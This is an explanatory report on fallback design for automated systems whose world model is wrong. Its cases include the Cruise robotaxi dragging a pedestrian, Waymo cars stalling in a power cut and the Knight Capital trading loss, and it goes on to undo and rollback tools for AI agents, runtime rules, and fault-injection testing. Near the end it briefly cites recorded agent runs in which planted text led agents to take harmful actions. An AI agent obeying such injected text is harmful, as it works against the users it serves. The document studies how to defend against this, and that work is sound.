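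Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 leave the matter to the safety case. A careful manufacturer could list what each kind of stop depends on and show that at least one remains possible after every failure, and an authority could insist on seeing this. But another manufacturer might name an in-lane stop as the response to a camera fault without showing how the car would find the lane. The reporting guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its examples of reportable system failures include lost redundancy, hardware failures and reduced computing capability. A wrong map, or a working camera whose images the software misinterprets, does not closely resemble these examples, although either could count as a reduced ability to drive.

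The EU's requirement to find the safest possible place is demanding for a car with good sensors but hard to apply to one without them, because a car has to perceive a place before it can judge its safety. For valet parking, the car may continue once it has confirmed its position, but the amendment sets no time limit for this and does not require a second source of information. A car with a wrong map could therefore use that same map to confirm its position. If it were unsure of its position for two seconds at 30 km/h, it would travel 17 m, more than the length of three parking spaces. The low speed limits the danger, because the example car could stop within 10 m, including its reaction time. The amendment also requires the car to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. This protection still works when the map is wrong if the car detects them with sensors that do not rely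 on the map.

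## When stopping a driverless car causes harm

The rules for automated driving treat a stopped car as safe, and a car that has pulled over as even safer. Two incidents in San Francisco cast doubt on both assumptions. In 2023 a driverless taxi dragged a woman along the road because it tried to reach a better place to stop. In 2025 driverless taxis made a traffic jam worse by stopping to wait for advice.

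### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan while a woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

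The times in the table count from the moment the taxi hit the woman.

| Time | Event | What the taxi's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | The woman walks across the taxi's lane | A pedestrian who will be gone in time, so the taxi speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her in the next lane at 21.7 mph | No predicted collision between them; steady tracking of her ends a second later |
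| −0.8 s | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 ft ahead | No need to brake yet |
| −0.25 s | The taxi starts to brake and steer | An unidentified object in the way |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision from the side |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath | No tracked pedestrian |
| 1.83 s | The taxi sets off again to pull over | No tracked pedestrian |
| 5.8 s | A front wheel has been slipping because her body resists the car | Wheel slip, which triggers a gradual stop |
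| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest | |

The taxi dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries. According to Exponent, the taxi would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the taxi moved again. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying put, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. The last was a map error, in which the taxi did not register that it was already in the outermost lane.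 CarExpert reports that this error was not a leading cause.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The software applied the response its developers had chosen for a side collision to a frontal collision with a pedestrian, partly because the taxi's own body hid the woman from its lidar. The software therefore had the least information about the area immediately around the car, where it most needed reliable information before moving. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

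The taxi finally stopped because wheel slip triggered an alarm. A wheel was turning much faster than the car was moving, which was evidence that something was wrong even though the software could not tell what. Without this alarm, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 ft. But the alarm triggered only after about four seconds of dragging, and the taxi took another three seconds to stop.

Remote staff could have recognised the situation sooner. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that the taxi had hit a person, but the taxi was already pulling over because its software had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded Cruise cars blocked traffic, may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly.

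### What the regulators learned and what Cruise changed

Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman, which would mean the fallback had worked. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one of the DMV's stated reasons was that the company did not disclose, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the taxi had dragged her. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, already knew about the dragging when the company spoke to regulators and the media. NHTSA separately investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

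Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the United States on 26 October and recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles a week later. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. With the updated software, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

The update corrects the response to this kind of collision, but Koopman argues more generally that a car shouldn't move after a crash until its software has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who may be under the car. If it hasn't, the car should wait for remote staff.

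### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for remote staff works only if someone is free to answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

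Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company gives no figures for the requests or delays, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the procedure failed.

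Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs help about once every 1,000 minutes. Staff then receive about one request a minute. If the requests are independent, more than five arrive in the same minute only about once a day, so a team that can answer five a minute seems large enough.

Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car ask for help about once every 50 minutes. The staff receive 20 requests in the first minute and can answer only five. After 10 minutes about 136 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait 27 minutes. Cars already waiting send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then 750 of the 1,000 cars are stationary. Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests per car would still leave 500 cars waiting. Doing both would only just let the staff keep pace.

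Stopped cars can block each other, which can make the real situation worse than the model. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case, because staff who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until another one does.

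As the power cut continued and officials asked people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service resumed by Sunday evening. Waymo then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and continue to update its training for first responders.

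The new information should reduce the number of requests, which is more useful in a large power cut than adding a few staff. But the cars then all depend on the same information. If it is wrong about an area, every car there may make the same mistake, and a person has less chance to correct a car that crosses more decisively. During the power cut, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, so the rules for a four-way stop did not apply there.

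### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

In the freeway incidents of 2026, by contrast, cars kept driving when they should not have. The incidents also show how a company can apply a fallback to its whole fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events up to June, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the later ones.

| Date | Incidents | Response |
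|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New freeway restrictions the next day, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed lanes | Software update on 6 November |
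| 9 November | Three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California | California's freeway ban, a nationwide pause and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

In May, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Like the Cruise taxi, some may have moved away from a lesser danger into a greater one. The recall software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that its cars returned to freeways in California and Arizona in late July and early August.

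Wilkins (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the update of 6 November was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three cars entered the closure near Burlingame three days later. In the same week, a Waymo car tried to pass two police cars that were weaving across a San Francisco freeway to slow the traffic behind them. Rivers adds that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

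California's ban took effect on 11 November. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. The nationwide pause also affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from those events. The other followed a collision at a junction where a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Cruise's software had similarly stopped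 accounting for a woman once it could no longer track her. A car's software needs to keep a record of why the car stopped, even when the sensors can no longer detect the cause.

Waymo finished correcting the hand-signal defect on 6 November. On 30 November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and its cars remained off freeways.

### The pause as a fallback for the whole fleet

Waymo's pause on freeway driving requires only a map that shows which roads are freeways. Its software updates could work only if the cars recognised cones, signs or closed ramps, which they had repeatedly failed to do. The pause therefore meets the requirement that a fallback should not depend on the component that has failed, provided the cars can still drive safely on city streets.

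Deciding to use the fallback takes longer than carrying it out. The pauses in April and May followed reviews by a company safety committee, while eight events over five weeks in the autumn led to a software update instead. Each decision came after cars had entered closed lanes. A car that is already among construction workers needs its own fallback, so the June changes gave remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered a construction zone. But several cars can follow the same route into the same closure, as seven did on 18 May, so requests for help may also arrive together.

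Some of the harm falls on passengers. Barmann notes that Waymo's trips between San Francisco and its airport stopped for the second time in 2026. If passengers switch to human drivers, and those drivers crash more often on freeways than Waymo's cars do, the pause may also cause crashes.

### What the crash record can show

Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. If so, a mile in a human-driven car carries 20 times the risk of a serious crash as a mile in a Waymo. That is a strong reason not to withdraw the whole fleet over a few alarming incidents, but a weaker reason not to pause freeway driving, because a single figure for all roads may mostly reflect city streets.

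The fleet's safety record also puts an upper limit on how often fallbacks could be causing serious crashes. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and the fleet has one, which is 95 percent fewer. If a faulty fallback caused an additional serious crash every 10 million miles, the fleet's total would rise to 11, only 45 percent fewer than human drivers, and the change would be hard to miss. But if the fault caused one every 100 million miles, the total would rise from one to two, which could easily be chance. Cruise's estimate for its own fault covered the whole range between these two rates.

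Other harm from fallbacks would not appear in the record. The crash count leaves out the closed-lane events, none of which led to a collision, and it would leave out a taxi that held up an ambulance at a dark junction. The Cruise accident would probably have counted as one serious crash even if the taxi had stayed still after running over the woman, so the count would miss the additional harm from dragging her. To judge fallbacks directly, regulators would need to know how often cars used them, where and for how long the cars stopped, and what happened around them.

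### Stop, creep or leave the lane

After a collision, moving the car clears the lane but risks injuring someone trapped underneath. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute, moving without a check is justified only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. There was no basis for such a low estimate in Cruise's case, because the software had braked for an unidentified object in case it was a person.

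At a dark traffic light, though, moving is usually better than stopping, because the car hasn't hit anything and would block traffic from several directions if it stopped in the junction. It should cross or pull over if its sensors show that the way is clear. Stopping can still be right when the hazard is ahead, as at the flooded road in San Antonio.

Creeping is a compromise for a car that has to move but may be wrong about its surroundings. At 5 m/s the example car can stop within 5 m, so a car that unexpectedly enters a construction zone could slow down and edge out. This works only if its sensors can detect people close to the car, which the lidar on the Cruise taxi could not do.

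### Act alone or ask a person

The Cruise taxi acted before anyone could advise it, and the Waymo taxis waited for advice that came too late. A designer can reduce both problems by deciding in advance what the car does if nobody answers. After a collision with a possible pedestrian, it should stay still for as long as necessary. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it could wait for a set time, then treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed if its sensors show a clear path.

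Remote staff can be useful even when they see only what the car's cameras show. In the Cruise accident, the cameras had recorded the woman, and people watching the video recognized what had happened when the software did not. Staff would be less help if the cameras had failed.

### Limit how many cars stop together

A company cannot safely limit stops by forbidding them, because even if 100 cars have already stopped, the next one may have a good reason to stop too. The company has to act earlier, by limiting the number of cars in the affected area.

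In the power-cut model, staff who can answer five requests a minute can support 250 moving cars. The company should therefore take the other 750 off the road as soon as it detects the power cut, starting with cars that have no passengers. About as many cars would be stopped as if the company did nothing, but they would be in parking spaces instead of at junctions. The company's central computers could detect the power cut early by checking whether several cars report dark traffic lights within a few minutes, and then stop sending cars into the area before the queue forms.

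## Fallbacks for AI agents and other software systems

Many systems act only through software and have no physical fallback such as parking a car. An AI agent, for example, is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as databases, e-mail and payment services. Switching it off does not recall a message it has sent or reverse a payment it has made. Its designers also seldom write down its world model, which may consist of assumptions such as "this is a test database".

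### Six ways to respond

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a conference. It has booked a flight and is about to book a hotel when it discovers that it has the wrong dates.

| Fallback | In this example | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The agent books nothing more | The period for free cancellation runs out |
| Withdraw permissions | The agent loses access to the payment card | It can't pay to change the flight |
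| Undo | Software restores an earlier copy of the calendar | The copy lacks entries that a colleague has added since |
| Compensate | The agent cancels the flight and accepts a fee | If the new dates are also wrong, the fee is wasted |
| Ask a person | The traveller decides | The fare rises before the traveller answers |
| Use a simpler, checked program | A fixed program cancels bookings outside the conference dates | It uses the same wrong dates |

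Halting is especially risky between steps that belong together. If an agent takes £500 from one account and stops before paying it into another, the money is missing from both. A database can prevent this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but it can't do this for changes in another company's systems. Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga pattern of 1987 instead pairs each step with a compensating action. If the process fails after step 3, the system compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

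*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply similar ideas to language models. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS records the actions it takes so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them. An operator who withdraws an agent's permissions should therefore make sure that some program can still carry out the compensating actions.

### What an undo can restore

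*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from its effects on the world. Software can always roll back the beliefs by deleting part of the text the model works from, but it can reverse only some of the effects.

Rolling back the beliefs may not help either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents to their state just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it. Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 68 runs, but agents acted on it in only 7. They typically changed their next action but kept the wrong belief. These figures are estimates, because a language model judged what would have helped and nobody reran the tasks.

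A restored agent may also pay for something twice. Ordinary software can repeat a request with its original key, so the payment service can detect the duplicate. A language model writes the request again from scratch, so the key may not match.

Some newer tools try to prevent such repetition. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. The agent can call this tool when, for instance, it comes to believe that its approach rests on a wrong assumption. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its software environment together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. A tool that the agent has to call itself helps only if the agent notices its mistake, which the agents in the 95 runs rarely did.

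*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) argues that an agent can exactly undo a change only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent e-mail fails the last condition however good the records are. In the paper's draft classification of 536 tools, 203 change something, 115 of them irreversibly. The true number of irreversible tools may be higher, because a reviewer who checked a sample agreed with only about half of the ratings and usually judged the remaining tools in the sample harder to reverse.

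They also tested what happens when software restores a file's original version after an agent, and then a colleague, have edited it. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A program that merged the versions preserved this work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. In a database test, the rollback command had no effect because the tool had already made its change permanent. The tests used small artificial files and never had two people editing at once, so real recoveries may be harder.

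### Knight Capital's return to its old code

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital made a software error much worse by trying to undo an update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how.

Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, which left the function unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest the function after the change.

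A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, flagged orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending new orders.

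Staff looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old version was a familiar fallback, but it had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. That morning's orders did, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would also pay $12 million to settle charges that its safeguards were inadequate.

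Halting the router would have been a much better fallback, but Knight had no procedure for doing so and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted within about a second. Some customers' orders would have gone unfilled, and Knight would still have had to sell some unwanted shares, but its losses would probably have been tiny by comparison.

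### Market-wide trading halts

US stock exchanges have an automatic halt, but it responds to falls in the whole market. According to IEX, a stock exchange, the financial industry adopted it after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. The current rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, set thresholds at falls in the S&P 500 index of 7, 13 and 20 percent from the previous day's close. JD Supra, a legal news site, explains that trading stops for 15 minutes if the index reaches either of the first two thresholds before 3:25 p.m., and ends for the day if it reaches the third.

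The halt would not have stopped Knight, whose orders distorted the prices of particular shares but moved the whole index by far less than 7 percent. Halting a market is also simpler than halting an agent, because everyone stops together and each trade has either happened or not. Even so, a trader who has bought one share and planned to offset the risk by selling another may be left with that risk until trading resumes.

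The exchanges had used the halt only once, in 1997, before using it four times in March 2020. Sidley (2020) reports that after each of the first three halts, prices recovered slightly and then ended the day even lower. After the fourth, the index closed down more than 5 percent. The halts are meant to give traders time to assess information, so these falls do not show that they failed. According to DerivSource, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. But four halts in one crisis are too few to tell how much of this would have happened without them.

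### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, suggests monitoring an AI system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and disabling the system if they appear. Where switching it off would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a trustworthy backup system should bring it to a safe state. In the paper's driving example, the backup has fewer safety requirements and a world model with weaker assumptions.

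The proposal also includes time-limited deployment, in which the AI may act only for a fixed period. The system then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the AI passes verification again. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99 percent over 100 steps but 37 percent over 10,000. Dividing a long deployment into short periods reduces the total risk only if the repeated checks detect that the model has become wrong.

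The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a design based on Black-Box Simplex, in which the verifier has to show that recovery will still be very likely after each action. It also calls for a runtime monitor to look for differences between the real environment and the model. An alarm would cast doubt on the backup's proof too, so the backup needs the weaker assumptions that the guaranteed safe AI paper recommends.

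By 2026 the programme had changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that developing specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems.

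Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, still includes runtime monitoring. It also describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three, but it presents these as a later application and reports no finished example. By May 2026 the tools were fully funded, including the 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

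### Open-ended and narrow deployments

Critics of the approach argue that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. The objection also applies to fallbacks, because nobody can verify that a state is safe without defining what safe means there. Suppose an agent that runs a company's office discovers that its staff records are wrong. It has no safe fallback equivalent to a car standing still, because people may not get their wages if it stops, and it may pay the wrong people if it continues.

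*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that proofs can allow for uncertainty about the model, and that every safety method relies on assumptions that could be wrong. It also argues that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. That argument is weaker for accidents, since Knight's router caused enormous losses without any plan. None of these replies identifies a safe state for the office agent.

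The stronger reply is to begin with narrower tasks, where a safe state is easier to find. A machine that makes DNA can refuse an order if it cannot establish that the sequence is harmless. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favour well-understood, predictable problems that people already handle by some other method. That method is meant as a standard of comparison, but it could also serve as a fallback. An electricity grid could return to its present way of matching supply and demand, provided its operators keep that method working and confirm that it still suits the current grid, since old methods can stop suiting the systems around them, as Knight's old code did.

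Designers can make a broader agent more like a narrow one by letting it take only reversible actions on its own. Otherwise, the agent needs someone to consult, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent consults its mentor.

### Runtime rules for agents

Operators can also enforce rules while an agent works. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or make the language model reconsider. For example, a rule can require the user's approval before the agent transfers money to someone outside the user's family.

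With these rules, a household robot completed none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, compared with as many as 79 percent in one category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell with the rules, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In tests with an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs, but the researchers judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. An automated car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios.

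The researchers based their handwritten rules on descriptions of the dangers being tested, so these results are weak evidence of how well such rules handle unforeseen dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 71 percent of the robot's hazards and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

Rules that list what is allowed handle unforeseen events better than rules that list what is forbidden. One AgentSpec rule lets the robot pour water only onto approved objects, such as houseplants, so it also protects objects that nobody thought of. But if the robot stops just before pouring water onto a laptop, it is still holding a full mug beside the laptop. A predefined action, such as returning to the sink, would be a more complete fallback.

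*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes combining responses. An operator could pause an agent, refer a decision to a person who then narrows what the agent may do, or postpone an action and roll back if no answer arrives in time. Rollback is the most demanding of these. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and rarer still for external effects such as payments. Most of the surveyed systems do not record which actions followed from which stored facts, so if a fact turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell which actions to undo.

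Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule under which an agent that has read any data must ask for approval before using a tool that could send data to an unapproved destination. They applied the rule to recorded runs, including 29 in which planted text had led the agent to take a harmful action. The rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks before any change would have paused 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times (about 1.6 times per run), only nine more requests in total than the simpler rule. No one responded to these requests, so the test did not measure how often people would have approved a harmful action out of habit.

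## Testing a fallback and returning control afterwards

Tests of a fallback often leave out the situation it is meant for, in which the world differs from the model. If engineers test the example car in a simulator whose brakes always deliver 6 m/s², they may find programming errors, but they cannot discover that real brakes deliver less.

### One fallback in three test environments

Jäger and colleagues tested their wheeled robot in three settings. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the advanced controller's steering commands to provoke a switch. The decision module predicted the robot's state one control period (0.05 s) ahead and switched if no baseline controller could recover from that state.

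In a simulator that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m in 4,000 runs. In Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, with added wheel slip and sensor noise, the same rule let the robot stray by up to 3.3 m. The real robot strayed by up to 11.4 m, with 27 safety violations in 48 interventions.

Predicting further ahead made the system switch earlier. Tests in Gazebo, a realistic simulator, revealed most of the problem but not all of it. Predicting ten periods ahead was enough in Gazebo, and on the real robot when either of two baseline controllers ran alone. When the system could switch between the two controllers, the real robot strayed up to 1.11 m with ten periods but stayed within 0.7 m with 15.

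### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately making a component fail and observing the response. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied it to ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source programs for flying drones. Their tool disables a simulated drone's sensors around the time the drone changes from one phase of flight to another. It found 165 unsafe scenarios in two hours per flight plan, while random fault injection found 5. They traced the 165 to 10 previously unknown bugs.

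In one case, the fallback caused a drone to crash. The drone's motion sensors failed less than 2 m above the ground, at the end of a landing. The software detected the failure and began to fly the drone home by GPS, which measures height too imprecisely for that manoeuvre near the ground. The drone could have finished landing instead. Because the landing took less than 4 s of an 80 s flight, injecting failures at random would have taken nearly 10 hours to find this bug with 98 percent certainty.

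Random tests can be falsely reassuring. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Their guided search found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, whereas several weeks of random fault injection found none.

Taylor and colleagues simulated only sensors that stop working and report their own failure, so the software always received a correct alarm. Real alarms are less dependable. For example, PX4's documentation requires a fail-safe response when GPS is lost, but *PGPATCH*, a study of bugs in robotic vehicles, identifies three conditions in which PX4 does not trigger one.

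Tests also need to include sensors that give plausible but wrong readings. If the example car's speed sensor reads 10 percent low, it shows 18 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The car would then begin its stop 36 m from the obstacle instead of 43.3 m, and hit the obstacle at 9.4 m/s.

### Altered dynamics

Engineers can test a fallback against a wrong model of motion by changing the simulated machine after finishing the design. Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* with a one-wheeled balancing board that a computer drives by shifting a weight. The fallback brakes when the predicted braking path would leave the safe area. It allows for errors of 20 to 30 percent in the board's response to the weight.

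| Simulated board | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Within the range the design allows for | 1.8 percent |
| Slower response, stronger response or more drift than the design allows for | 6.0 to 12.3 percent |
| Shifting the weight sets the board's acceleration instead of its speed | At least 99 percent |

Harwani and colleagues state that the first result shows only whether the design handles the uncertainty it was built for, not whether its models are correct. The last row changes the form of the equations, and adjusting the numbers could not have covered that change. The researchers had assumed the original form without confirming it by experiment, and the complete system has not yet driven the real board.

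Other changes did little harm. With changes to how the board turns, or with added position errors of 2 cm and a delay of 0.1 s, at most 1.3 percent of runs had a violation. The braking rule does not use the model of how far the board turns, so errors in that model mostly made the board slower to complete its route. Testers can therefore also use a list of what the fallback depends on to decide what to alter first.

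A safety filter can still protect a system when its model is wrong. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a planner with friction reduced to 85 and then 70 percent of the value the models assumed. At 85 percent, the planner was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts without the filter and on none with it. At 70 percent, it was unsafe on 7 layouts without the filter and on 1 with it.

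Gentle tests can miss a weakness, though. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) describes a filter designed with a simplified model of a balancing robot. With more realistic dynamics, it completed all 16 smooth manoeuvres but only 8 of 16 that stressed the actuators.

### Drills in service

A drill tests the fallback in the real system, including the staff. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook moves users' traffic from a failing data centre to healthy ones. Facebook practises this with drain tests, which move live traffic when nothing has failed. In the more than four years the paper covers, Facebook had over 100 data-centre disasters, or about one every two weeks, so it could compare its drills with many real emergencies.

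Few systems have that much experience. The website of the engineering conference @Scale (2026) describes mandatory drills for recovering from major infrastructure outages. These outages are so rare that engineers hardly ever use the recovery tools outside the drills.

Drills also leave out part of the emergency. SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that Facebook's drills did not cut the electricity to the servers, so they could test whether traffic moved correctly, but not whether a power failure would also disable something needed to move it. Similarly, a taxi company that tested its cars' emergency stops on a dry, closed track would not learn how they stop on ice.

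### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. In *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a simulated robot that balances on a ball had no collisions in 50 random runs, which supports a claim that its collision rate is below 6 percent. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

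Genuine alarms accumulate slowly. The taxi fleet used earlier to illustrate false alarms has only about five a week, so it would need 60 weeks to collect 300 and 115 years to collect 30,000. Its 50 false alarms a week also exercise the fallback, but only in conditions where the world model is still good enough.

The trials must also resemble the conditions in which people will rely on the fallback. Jäger and colleagues' 4,000 simulated runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.075 percent for a robot that obeys their equations, but the real robot, under the same rule, had violations in more than half of its interventions. The trials should be independent too. Seven Waymo cars that entered the same roadworks in May 2026 provided much less information than seven separate incidents would have. After a major software update, the count of trials may have to start again.

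### When the alarm stops

An alarm can stop while the fault remains. A car that has stopped on ice no longer detects wheel slip because its wheels are not turning. On Air France flight 447, the stall warning stopped as the stall deepened, and the flight directors reappeared by themselves, still indicating a climb. ASTM F3269 permits a monitor to return control to the unverified function once that function behaves acceptably, but the function may behave as designed even when the world model is wrong.

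Wang and colleagues warn that a switch may resume a controller in a different internal state from the one used in the safety check. For example, a speed controller that adds up past errors could accumulate a large total while the fallback holds the car still, then accelerate hard when it regains control.

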